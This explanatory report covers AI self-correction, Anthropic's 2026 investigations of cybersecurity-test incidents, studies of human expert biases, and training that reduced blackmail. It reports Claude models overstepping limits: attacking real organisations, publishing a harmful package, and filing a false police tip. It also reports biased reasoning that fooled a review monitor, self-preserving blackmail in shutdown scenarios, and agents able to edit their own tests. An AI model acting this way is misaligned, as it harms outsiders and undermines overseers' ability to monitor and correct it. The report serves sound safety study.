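Reasoning models now do much of their correction before answering. Tsui found little or no blind spot in them. Qwen3-235B recovered from planted errors in its own reply about 33% of the time with its reasoning stage turned off and 88% with it turned on. In a small test by Chen and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 explicitly rejected the false claim every time, whether or not the researchers relabelled it. The failure to correct planted errors therefore seems mainly limited to models that answer without a reasoning stage.

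Training can also make a model more likely to doubt correct work. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) measured how often a model wrote "Wait" after a partial solution. Reinforcement learning raised the rate from 47.1% to 73.7% when the solution contained a planted error, and from 19.9% to 25.4% when it did not. If 100 out of 1,000 partial solutions contained an error, the model would write "Wait" about 303 times after this training, 74 of them in response to a real error. Before reinforcement learning, it would write "Wait" about 226 times, 47 of them in response to a real error. The trained model would catch many more errors, but more than three quarters of its doubts would still be false alarms. False alarms do little harm if the model then checks the work and keeps what is correct.

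Models have become better at correcting their errors, but they still judge long pieces of work unreliably. In a study by Kaddour and colleagues, coding agents greatly overestimated the chance that a finished patch was correct, even after searching it for bugs.

### Outside checkers

A reliable outside check can identify which answers a model should keep. If the model keeps every answer that passes, *d* is zero and repeated attempts cannot lower its accuracy. The model that began at 80% and repaired 20% of its errors each round would reach about 93% after five rounds, instead of falling towards 77%.

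In machine-checked mathematics, a proof assistant such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules. When a step fails, the proof assistant reports where, so the model's main task is to propose repairs. The model can fail hundreds of times and still end with a correct proof, because the proof assistant rejects the failed attempts. The survey by Kamoi and colleagues includes an early example, a 2023 system called Baldur. AI systems now produce machine-checked proofs of research-level results.

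*LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026) applied a similar method to logic problems. A model translated each problem into a formal program, a separate solver ran it, and the model used the result to revise its translation. These revisions accounted for most of the improvement. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 93.9% of the problems with fewer than one revision each on average. Stronger reasoning models made better use of the solver's feedback, the opposite of what Li found when models had no outside feedback.

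A checker can test only what someone has written down in a form it can process. A proof can be valid even if its formal statement does not express what the mathematician meant, and a solver can correctly solve a badly translated puzzle. Software tests have the same weakness, and a coding agent may be able to edit them.

Another AI model is a less dependable checker than a proof assistant. Reitich gave Llama 3.2 worked solutions from a Mistral model that was much worse at the same arithmetic problems. Llama corrected 32 of its own 81 wrong answers but changed 114 of its 419 right answers to wrong ones, so its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. When Mistral was given Llama's solutions, its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%.

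Advice from a weaker model can therefore do more harm than good if the stronger model relies on it too much. This will be a particular problem for the most capable systems, which have no stronger model to review them. They need checks that work even when the reviewer is no more intelligent than they are. The billing company could calculate the due dates independently and keep the results in a file that its agent cannot change, although this would catch only errors in the dates.

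## Incidents in which Claude misread or disregarded signs that it should stop

An agent may know that attacking a real company's computers is wrong and still not treat its target as real. Claude models made this kind of mistake in several security tests in 2026. Anthropic later replayed some runs from chosen points, changed what the model saw and counted how often it still went ahead. The replays are better evidence than the models' own accounts of whether they recognized a target as real.

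### Anthropic's first explanation

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which Anthropic published on 30 July, reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

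The tests were "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to break into a fictional company's computer and find a hidden piece of information. Claude was told in its prompts that it had no internet access, but was given no limits on where it could search. It did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that built the tests.

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It said Claude had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were part of a simulation. Anthropic was also encouraged that the newest of the three models had stopped when it realised that its target was real.

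Anthropic had changed its view by 31 August, when its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) named motivated reasoning and recklessness as likely causes. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, reported a fourth incident that the first search had missed. That paper called motivated reasoning "biased reasoning", meaning that a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. Recklessness is a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm.

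| Model | Effect on outsiders | What the model said they were | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 outside systems installed its harmful software, and it entered a security company's database | Parts of a simulated internet | Time ran out |
| Internal research model | It broke into one company's system | Other contestants' targets in a simulated internet | It recognised a real company and stopped |
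| Claude Opus 4.7 (the most aggressive of four runs) | It downloaded and altered a company's user records | A real company that was part of the exercise | The company's system stopped responding |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It changed an outside system's settings and read one person's private information | Machines connected with the exercise | It used up its computing allowance |

Anthropic withdrew its claim about what Claude had believed because the claim relied on Claude's own account. Models are often poor judges of their own behaviour, so a statement such as "this is a simulation" could be a sincere belief, an excuse or something in between. The September experiments tried to separate these possibilities. Anthropic was investigating its own models, and AI graders classified many of the responses, so comparisons between conditions are more reliable than any single percentage.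 METR has agreed to investigate independently.

### Evidence that Mythos 5 explained away

Mythos 5 planned to publish a harmful package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. Early in the run, it wrote that doing this on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that the registry was simulated, partly because the year on the computers was 2026, which it took as a sign of staging. When security scanners later installed the package, Mythos 5 took them for scripted characters.

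To test whether Mythos 5 could have read the evidence correctly, Anthropic showed each result from the run to separate copies of the model, without the rest of the record. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly described only three results, about 1%, as signs of the real internet.

Some of this gap is reasonable, because the copies had not read the prompt saying there was no internet access. Suppose the prompt leads an agent to put the chance that it is on the real internet at 1%, and each new observation is twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. After ten independent observations, the odds that the internet is real are

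(1/99) × 2<sup>10</sup> ≈ 10.3

which is a probability of about 91%. A false prompt can therefore excuse an agent's first mistakes, but it is a poor excuse for a belief that survives more than a thousand actions. Mythos 5 protected its belief by supposing that the simulation was very elaborate. If a simulation copies the internet perfectly, every observation is equally likely either way, and no evidence can count against it. But an agent should consider such a perfect copy very improbable to begin with.

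Researchers also paused the run at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to its plan, it acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of answers. By the time it published the package, it almost never did. It acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when told that its operators would not read the reply, compared with 13% otherwise.

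In some answers, Mythos 5 conceded a small chance of real harm, such as 10%. When the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the concession 56% of the time and stopped or limited its actions 7% of the time. In one exchange, it had put the chance that its target was real at 5%, but when questioned it called this figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1% or 2%.

### Whether stronger evidence changed its actions

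Mistaken beliefs do not seem to have been the whole problem, because better evidence did not make Mythos 5 act more cautiously. Researchers returned to the point where it was about to commit to its plan and edited the record to include clearer signs that the target was a real system. The share of replays in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still took actions outside the test environment in about 45% of replays, the same as before.

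Anthropic attributed the incident to recklessness as well as bias. An agent needs more confidence before acting when a mistake would do more harm. Claude risked attacking real people's computers to gain a point in an exercise, so even a 10% chance that the target was real should have been enough to stop it.

When researchers added a line saying that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, Mythos 5 never continued by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to carry out the same plan. A reminder to deal only with systems named in the task stopped it immediately in 90% of replays if the reminder came last, but in 40% if the model had taken three more turns since the reminder. Anthropic suspects that a model's own recent activity gives it a kind of momentum.

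Tools for reading the model's internal activity gave weaker evidence. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, one tool produced a description suggesting the surroundings were real. The tool's descriptions can include fabricated details, and Anthropic considers the result inconclusive. It is unclear whether Mythos 5 failed to recognise the danger or recognised it at some level and carried on.

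Mythos 5's written reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's monitors, a Claude model that reviews records after the fact. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the claim that everything was simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning and showed it only the instructions, actions and results, it flagged about 50%. A second model is therefore a weak check on whether the first has misread its situation if it reads the first model's justifications along with the evidence.

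### A real target that the model assumed was allowed

Claude Opus 4.7 had a fictional target with almost the same name as a real company, and it found that company's website. It wrote that the site and its users were real, but wrongly assumed that the company was part of the exercise because the names matched and it could reach the site from the test network.

When researchers interrupted the run, Opus 4.7 said in 89% of answers that the company was real and in 75% that it had permission to access the system. When they then asked who had given this permission and whether it covered a real company's working system, Claude always conceded that it did not. It had the knowledge to recognise the mistake, but in replays of key moments it considered ownership or permission only 1.5% of the time.

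Further evidence that the target was real had almost no effect, as we would expect of a model that already believed this. Opus 4.7 acted against the site in 67% of replays when they included a record showing that the business was years old, and in 69% when they did not. A notice on the site saying that access was not permitted reduced the figure to 23%, and in most of those cases Claude only read information. A direct note from the operator reduced it to zero.

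Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 could both have agreed beforehand that attacking an unwilling company would be a failure. But one was wrong about whether its target company was real, and the other was wrong about whether its target was willing. A general warning against attacking outsiders might not have corrected either mistake.

### Models that tried to stop

In the fourth incident, in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It recognised that it could no longer solve the exercise and tried to abort the task, but a fault in Anthropic's test software stopped the abort command from working. Claude tried to give up seven more times during the run.

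In the meantime, Claude looked for permitted ways to reach the target, then moved on to someone else's machine. It considered the possibility that it was attacking an unrelated party in only 1% of its reasoning passages, and it never asked in them whether it had permission. Anthropic is less worried about this incident than the other three, largely because Claude tried to stop. Its designers had removed the safest way to stop, but the broken command does not explain why Claude took so little care over whose machine it entered.

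The internal research model also lost its target, which the test software shut down automatically after 24 hours. Unlike Mythos 5, it spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, but it wrongly decided it was in a sealed replica. It later recognised a real company's name and stopped its attack. Anthropic took this as a hopeful sign in July, but when researchers later replayed the run from that point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

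If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every further ten actions, about half of such runs would stop within 120 actions. If its decisions depended strongly on one another, it might never stop, and Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth. The model stopped in every replay when researchers began its reasoning with a statement that the company was real.

Giving the model a working way to exit made a large difference. In another test, the instructions allowed it to end the task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. The model left within four turns in every replay when it was offered this exit soon after its target disappeared. When the offer came later, while the model was debating whether the internet was real, it left within ten turns in only 40% of replays. This suggests that an exit works best if the model is offered it before finding another way to continue.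 Gomez's tool for reporting faulty tests had a similar benefit.

### Restrictions that Claude worked around

Claude was instructed to attack something in the security tests, so its mistakes there may not carry over to ordinary work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) described less serious incidents in a wider range of tasks. Claude had run commands on outside servers, submitted sensitive forms on real websites and obtained data that required payment or a token. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic said the known cases had minimal effects.

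Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic describing most of these cases as "persistence", in which Claude cannot complete a task as given and "works around a restriction instead of stopping". Such a restriction is itself a sign that the model should stop, whereas in the security tests Claude had to infer from indirect evidence that it had gone too far.

The best-known case is less clearly an example of Claude persisting when it should have stopped. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, was carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. It filled in the tip form, writing that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" in the area, although the site gave no description of a suspect. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia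 Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions prohibited purchases, new accounts, personal data and destructive submissions, but not filling in forms in general.

Haiku may have treated the form as another example task. A person given the same instructions would probably have seen that inventing evidence about a murder was wrong, even though no rule mentioned it. The site marked the tip as spam and did not forward it. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, and they called the delay "unacceptable".

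### The designers' share

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* attributes the four security incidents to how companies arrange such tests, rather than to four separate failures by models. There is a good case for this, since the prompts were false, nobody had defined which systems were off limits, one fictional company shared its name with a real one, and one exit did not work. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been offline as intended.

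Anthropic now asks testers to write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of statements such as "You do not have internet access". A model that trusted the old wording and then found a connection, as Claude did, could conclude that the internet it had reached must be simulated. The new wording applies whether or not the internet is real, so the model can obey it without deciding which is true.

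But the false prompts cannot explain why Mythos 5 acted the same way after seeing much stronger evidence. It also caused harm in a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately enabled internet access. The institute found unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs across several models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) puts the figure for Mythos 5 at 9 of 43 runs. The institute accepted that its design choices had enabled the incident "to some degree", as The Record reported, but it had not expected behaviour this severe.

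Differences between models also suggest that the test conditions were not the only cause. Anthropic built a simulated exercise that models could solve only by going outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 21% for the older Opus 4.6, 31% for the newer Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The rate therefore did not simply fall as models became more capable. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took these actions only when they had said that the environment was simulated. They were right, so their figures may overstate how often they would do the same to a real company.

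Changing a model's training also changed its behaviour. Researchers took a half-trained Mythos 5 and gave it more practice with tasks that a genuine obstacle made impossible, rewarding it only for accepting failure. The resulting model averaged about 2.8 on a 1-to-10 scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. Researchers also trained a version of Opus 4.8 on tasks that rewarded cheating. It attacked a simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary models they tested did so.

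Anthropic had already described milder forms of biased reasoning and recklessness. In one business test, Claude Fable 5 called price-fixing unethical and then justified taking part in it. But Anthropic had never tested a model in a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Although its staff knew about both problems in general, they did not foresee that their own tests would produce such serious cases.

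## Whether human experts avoid biases they know about

People often know about a type of error and still fail to prevent it, as Anthropic's staff did before the security tests. Psychologists have studied this in experts since at least the 1970s. They call an error a bias if it tends to go in one direction. For example, people usually underestimate how long a job will take.

Experts normally want to get the right answer, so an expert who knows about a bias has roughly completed two of the five steps, knowledge and motivation. Studies of experts therefore mostly test whether they also complete the other three, which are self-prediction, recognition and repair. The experts' knowledge ranged from general theory in some studies to a detailed record of past failures in others.

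### Trained researchers and small samples

For *Belief in the law of small numbers*, Tversky and Kahneman (1971) gave a questionnaire to psychologists at two professional meetings. One question described an experiment with 20 subjects that supported the researcher's theory, with a *z* score of 2.23. A *z* score compares a result with the variation that chance alone would produce, and researchers usually call a score of about 2 or more significant. The psychologists had to estimate how likely it was that 10 more subjects, analysed separately, would also give a significant result.

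The median answer was about 85%, but a reasonable estimate is 48%. Only 9 of the 84 respondents answered between 40% and 60%. If the first experiment measured the effect accurately, the expected score for 10 subjects is

2.23 × √(10/20) ≈ 1.58

In the question, the test for the second group was slightly easier, with a threshold of 1.645. The expected score is still just below this, so the chance of success is a little under half.

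Tversky and Kahneman concluded that people expect even a small sample to resemble the population it came from. In their survey, mathematical psychologists gave almost the same median answers as the audience at a general session. Tversky and Kahneman acknowledge that their respondents were not a representative sample, but later work supports the basic finding. In *Biased Beliefs About Random Samples* (2017), Benjamin, Moore and Rabin found that people given incentives to answer well still overestimated how often short runs of coin flips would be balanced between heads and tails.

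Answers to another question suggest why research experience might not correct the error. In the question, a student finds a surprising effect in 40 animals, then repeats the experiment with 20 and gets a weaker result in the same direction, which is no longer significant. The most common advice, given by 30 respondents, was to look for an explanation of the difference, but the two results were so close that chance could easily account for it. A researcher who finds a cause for every such difference never learns how much results vary by chance.

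Tversky and Kahneman doubted that people could unlearn the intuition that small samples closely resemble the population. They recommended that researchers calculate a study's power, which is its probability of detecting a real effect, before running it. The calculation works even if the researcher's intuition stays the same.

These psychologists knew the statistical theory, but nobody had warned them about this particular bias. The study therefore shows that knowing the theory is not enough to avoid the bias, but not whether a warning would have helped.

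### Judges and numbers they knew were random

People's estimates tend to move towards a number they have just considered, even an irrelevant one. Psychologists call this anchoring. *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006) tested it on legal professionals, who chose a sentence after considering a suggested one. In one study the suggestion came from an irrelevant source, in another the researchers told participants that it was random, and in a third the participants produced it themselves by throwing dice. The suggestion influenced their sentences in all three studies.

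InvestSMART's *Drop anchoring to improve returns*, an article for investors, reports that the researchers had loaded the dice to give either 3 or 9. Sentences averaged about 5 months after a 3 and 8 months after a 9. *Anchoring effect*, by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, describes a related study in which a computer science student played the prosecutor. Judges who considered a demand for 34 months gave sentences almost 8 months longer than judges who considered a demand for 12 months.

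One way to compare the two results is to divide the difference in sentences by the difference in the numbers suggested:

- dice: (8 − 5)/(9 − 3) = 50%
- student prosecutor: 8/(34 − 12) ≈ 36%

An anchor with no influence would give 0%, and a judge who simply adopted the suggestion would give 100%.

These cases were fictional, and the size of the effect in real courts is less certain. Palo Alto University's *Anchoring effects might have undesirable consequences* summarises an analysis of the legal research, which found somewhat weaker effects in criminal cases than in civil ones. A lower number from the other side reduced the first number's effect a little but did not eliminate it.

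The lawyers who threw dice must have known that the result had nothing to do with the crime. They knew something more specific than the psychologists did, because it concerned the very number that was distorting their judgement. But they could not tell that their own sentences had moved towards that number, because a judge who gives 8 months cannot see what they would have given after throwing a 3.

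### Philosophers who had studied the same puzzles

Some experts know both a bias and the exact type of question that produces it. *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy with 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects.

Participants judged two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In one version, someone flips a switch to send it down a side track, where it kills one person. In the other, someone pushes a hiker into its path. When the switch case came first, 24% of participants rated the two acts as equally good or bad, compared with 45% when it came second. The order affected their judgments even though it has no bearing on whether the acts differ morally.

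The researchers also used a well-known puzzle about wording. A disease will kill 800 people unless the authorities act. One programme saves 200 of them for certain, while the other has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. Some participants read the same options described by the number who would die.

| Group | Chose the gamble when the options described lives saved | Chose the gamble when the options described deaths |
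|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 32% | 79% |
| Other academics | 43% | 83% |

(These figures combine the disease puzzle with a similar one about a nuclear accident.)

Half of the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering, with instructions to consider other versions of the case and other ways of describing it. They spent about twice as long on the trolley cases as the other participants, but the effects of order and wording were no smaller. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who knew these puzzles, claimed expertise in them or said they already had a stable opinion. Philosophy professors who specialised in ethics showed a larger shift on the trolley cases (from 26% to 56%) than other philosophers (from 42% to 52%), though this difference could be due to chance.

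The study included enough philosophers and other academics to detect quite small differences between the two groups. But only 13% of the philosophers, or about 65 people, claimed expertise in wording effects, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit from that expertise.

Some also dispute that the wording effect is an error. A reader might take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200 and "600 will die" to mean at least 600, in which case preferring different options would be sensible. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that experts should know the puzzle intends exact numbers, so if this explanation were right, the effect should be smaller among them.

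One of their earlier results did not replicate. In 2012, they found that the order of the cases also changed which general principles philosophers accepted. Depending on the order, 46% or 62% agreed that it is worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect. In the 2015 study, the figures were 59% and 62%, so there was no clear difference. The effect on judgements about particular cases is better established, and Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* says that later studies have confirmed it.

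### Plans and past delays

The planning fallacy is the tendency to believe that one's own project will go to plan despite knowing that most similar projects have run late. Kahneman gives a well-known example of his own in *Beware the 'inside view'*.

In the 1970s, Kahneman led a team writing a school textbook on judgement and decision making. After about a year, the members privately estimated how long the rest would take, and their answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years.

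Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum development, how similar teams had done. Fox realised that about 40% had never finished and the others had taken seven to ten years. He also rated the present team slightly below average. Until then, he had not connected this knowledge with the team's own forecast, and had given an estimate much like everyone else's.

The team talked for a few minutes and carried on as before. It finished the book eight years later, and nobody used it. The story is told from memory, and an earlier version quoted in *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote* gives the chance of failure as one in two instead of 40%. In both versions, the experts heard the relevant evidence and did not dispute or act on it.

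Kahneman distinguishes an inside view, which builds a forecast from the details of the plan, from an outside view, which starts from the results of similar projects. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, tested why people neglect the outside view. They studied students, who were not experts in planning but had often experienced delays in their own work. In a classroom survey, students said they had finished about two thirds of their earlier projects later than expected.

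The researchers asked 37 students when they would finish their final-year theses. The 33 whose finishing dates they recorded had forecast an average of 33.9 days but took an average of 55.5. Even when the students assumed everything would go as badly as possible, they forecast 48.6 days. In another study, students spoke their thoughts aloud while forecasting. About 71% of those thoughts concerned plans for the task, and only 1% concerned past problems.

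In a further experiment, 123 students had one or two weeks to complete a computer assignment that took about an hour. Some recalled their past assignments before predicting when they would finish. Others recalled them and also had to describe how this assignment could follow the same pattern.

| Before making a forecast | Average forecast | Average result | Finished by the forecast time | Average size of error |
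|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra task | 5.5 days | 6.8 days | 29.3% | 1.8 days |
| Recalled past assignments | 5.3 days | 6.3 days | 38.1% | 2.0 days |
| Recalled them and linked them to this one | 7.0 days | 7.0 days | 60.0% | 1.9 days |

Recalling past assignments made no clear difference to students' forecasts. They typically remembered finishing about a day before a deadline, but still expected to finish this assignment much earlier. When students connected their past experience to the current assignment, their forecasts were no longer too optimistic on average. But they still could not tell which of them would be late, and individual forecasts were no more accurate, because some were now too long instead of too short.

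Buehler and colleagues found that students explained away their past delays, giving more temporary and specific reasons for their own missed forecasts than for a friend's. When other people predicted the students' finishing times, they relied more on past results and tended to overestimate the times.

Many professional projects also underperform despite more expertise and better management tools, according to a study of a large sample of public and private projects cited in PMI's *Planning for the planning fallacy*. Poor judgement is only part of the cause, since a builder may deliberately give a low estimate to win approval. Incentives also affect sincere forecasts. *An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy* reports that paying people for accurate predictions reduces the bias, while paying them to finish quickly makes it worse.

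### Seeing bias in other people

People are more likely to take precautions against a bias if they expect it to affect them. In *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), Pronin, Lin and Ross found that people see many biases more readily in others than in themselves. They described eight biases to 24 Stanford students, who rated their own susceptibility at 5.31 on a 9-point scale and the average American's at 6.75. A second group of 30 students rated themselves at 5.05 and their classmates at 5.85. Travellers at San Francisco airport showed a similar pattern.

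In a stronger test, 91 students compared themselves with other Stanford students on qualities such as objectivity and selfishness, and 79 rated themselves better than average overall. After reading that most people overrate themselves in this way, only 19 of the 79 (24%) accepted that their own ratings were too favourable.

Some of the 60 students who denied a bias may have been right. If about half of the 91 students really were better than average, around 46 of the 79 could have rated themselves correctly, and at least 33 did not. Only 19 admitted to a bias, so at least 14 rated themselves wrongly and denied being biased. This is still evidence of a blind spot, but a much smaller one than the 60 denials suggest.

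The students did not claim to be less prone to the planning fallacy than their classmates. Pronin and colleagues had predicted this exception, because a missed date makes the error obvious. People can therefore admit to a bias and still be subject to it, as the students with late theses were.

The blind spot has replicated well, but its cause is disputed. *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2022) found it again in two experiments with 1,057 people. One explanation is that people look for bias in themselves by examining their thoughts, where it is hard to detect, but judge others by what they do. Mandel and colleagues found more support for a simpler explanation. The usual questionnaire begins with a statement that people in general show a bias, so participants who believe it will naturally rate the average person as biased. The statement gives them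 much less reason to rate themselves that way.

In their first experiment, 74.4% of participants rated other people above the middle of the scale on average, while 49.6% rated themselves above it. Self-ratings also varied more, as this explanation predicts. Part of the blind spot may therefore come from how researchers ask the question. However, the problem extends beyond students. Mandel and colleagues cite studies in which forensic experts saw bias as much less of a problem for themselves than for their colleagues.

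Greater intelligence does not seem to remove the blind spot. Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich (2012) studied 482 students and found that those who scored higher on measures of cognitive ability tended to have slightly larger blind spots. The size of a student's blind spot was generally unrelated to how biased they were when tested, so the more able students were not justified in seeing themselves as less biased than others. A later study of different biases found that blind spots did not grow with ability, and that they were slightly smaller in people with higher mathematics scores.

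Some press coverage took this to mean that intelligent people are more biased. *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases*, an online post, points out that West and colleagues said nearly the opposite, that most biases weaken as cognitive ability rises. There are exceptions besides the blind spot. Stanovich et al. (2013) report that intelligence has very little relation to myside bias, the tendency to judge evidence and arguments in favour of what one already believes. Whether a more capable person avoids a known bias therefore depends a good deal on the bias.

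### What has helped

Weather forecasters are the usual example of experts with good calibration. In 1977, Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler reported that when American forecasters gave a certain chance of rain, it rained about that often. They answer the same kind of question every day and soon get a result that is hard to explain away. They also have computer forecasts to start from. Doctors often lack these advantages. In a 1981 study, Jay Christensen-Szalanski and James Bushyhead found that doctors greatly overestimated the chance that patients with a cough had pneumonia, although some caution is reasonable when missing a case is dangerous.

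Practice with feedback can also reduce biases in people whose daily routine doesn't provide it. Carey Morewedge and colleagues, in *Debiasing Decisions* (2015), trained people to avoid six biases, including anchoring and the bias blind spot. Some watched an instructional video, and others played a computer game that gave them practice and personal feedback. The game reduced biases by at least 32% immediately and at least 24% two months or more later. The video reduced them by at least 19% at both times.

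Such results might only show that people recognise the test they trained for. Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) checked this with 290 graduate students, who took the training either before or after a business case in their ordinary course. The case was based on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, and nobody told the students that it measured bias. Those who had already trained were less likely to choose the poor option, which relied on looking only for confirming evidence. This is good evidence that the training carries over to some extent, but the study used only one case, and the course timetable determined who trained first, rather than random assignment.

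Other methods leave the person's judgement alone and correct its result. *Planning Fallacy*, an online essay, recommends asking how long similar projects took and ignoring whatever seems special about this one. Bent Flyvbjerg developed a formal version called reference-class forecasting. In guidance for the British government in 2004, he used past cost overruns to calculate how much planners should add to their estimates. For a rail project, they would add 40% for an even chance of staying within budget, or 57% for an 80% chance.

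Someone has to choose suitable comparisons and insist on the correction, though the planners don't have to believe their own project is likely to go wrong. Kahneman's team had the comparison, but nobody insisted on the correction.

Checklists work similarly, by making people carry out steps they know about but might miss. Alex Haynes and colleagues (2009) studied a surgical checklist in eight hospitals around the world. After the hospitals introduced it, deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients, and complications fell from 11% to 7%. But David Urbach and colleagues (2014) found that after 101 hospitals in Ontario adopted checklists, deaths fell only from 0.71% to 0.65%, which could have been chance. Ontario's hospitals had fewer deaths to prevent, and staff there may have ticked the boxes without changing what they did. Both studies compared outcomes before and after the checklists were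 introduced, so other changes in the hospitals could also have affected the results.

Most of these successes depended on quick, clear feedback or on a procedure that did not require the expert to notice the bias. The philosophers who waited 15 seconds had only their knowledge and an instruction to think carefully.

### How far this applies to AI

These studies are evidence against the claim that a capable agent will avoid any setback it can foresee. The philosophers and Kahneman's team were intelligent, had the relevant knowledge and presumably wanted to be right, but they still made the errors. We can't infer from the studies how often an AI would fail in the same way, because similar errors can have different causes.

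People may explain away their delays partly to keep a good opinion of themselves, whereas language models' favourable forecasts about themselves may only repeat principles they learned in training. If so, a remedy that works by making people less defensive might do nothing for a model. But models could also pick up some human biases directly from the human writing they learn from.

Taking an outsider's view seems to help both people and models. Observers did not share the students' optimism about their assignments, and models tend to be less optimistic about other agents than about themselves, and more likely to correct errors that seem to be someone else's. Developers can use this even if the causes differ between people and models.

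The effect of order is much easier to measure in an AI than in a person. Philosophers remember the cases they have read, so researchers have to compare different people who saw them in different orders. A model can start each attempt with no memory of earlier ones, so researchers can give it the same two cases 1,000 times in each order. That would measure the effect of order on that one model to within about 4 or 5 percentage points. A company could then cancel much of the effect by giving copies of the model the cases in both orders and averaging their answers. Averaging would not help with a bias that all the copies share, such as overconfidence about a task.

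Developers can also adjust a model's forecasts to match its past results, much as planners add 57% to the cost of a railway. The adjustment works only while new jobs resemble the old ones, and it does not show which jobs will fail.

Many AI systems are at a disadvantage because they start each session afresh. A weather forecaster remembers being wrong yesterday, but these systems don't unless someone gives them a record of their results or retrains them. Developers could collect results from thousands of copies of a model, far more experience than any one person has. The model would still have to apply that record to its current task, and the students who merely recalled their past assignments did not apply what they recalled.

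Retraining can update every copy of an AI model at once, without each having to learn separately as people do. But weather forecasters get reliable feedback partly because they can't change the weather, whereas a coding agent may be able to edit the tests used to judge its work.

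## How training has removed known failures and sometimes caused them

Some failures that researchers had already described became rare in the models of 2026. This could be because models had become intelligent enough to avoid known failures, or because developers had measured each failure and trained against it. In the best-studied case, blackmail, there is good evidence that training was responsible.

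### The fall in blackmail

In 2025, Anthropic tested its Claude 4 models in a fictional company called Summit Bridge. Each model could read the company's email, where it learned that it was about to be shut down and that the executive responsible was having an affair. Palat's *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Claude Opus 4 turned to blackmail in up to 96% of runs. By May 2026, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had scored zero for blackmail on this evaluation, according to The Next Web (2026).

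*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated for Anthropic why models had resorted to blackmail in tests. The models could recognize the misconduct. One wrote that "using personal information as leverage could be considered blackmail", but decided that the stakes justified it. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of conversations, which did not teach it how to behave when it was using tools and acting alone. The researchers think it fell back on what it had learned in pre-training about how an AI behaves in a dramatic story. In a related test, misconduct was more common when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

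To separate the effect of training from that of greater ability, researchers can give copies of one model different safety training and compare them. The copies start with the same abilities, so a large difference in misconduct probably comes from the training. Kutasov and colleagues did this with Claude Sonnet 4, which had finished pre-training before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario and so could not have read about it. They averaged three tests, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

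| Extra training | Amount of text | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Refusals in situations much like the tests | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar refusals, with more reasoning about values | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Training on examples of good behaviour achieved little unless the examples also gave reasons for the behaviour. The most efficient training used texts in which an AI advised a person facing a dilemma, even though the AI did not face the dilemma itself. The model trained on these texts also did best on a broader assessment of misconduct.

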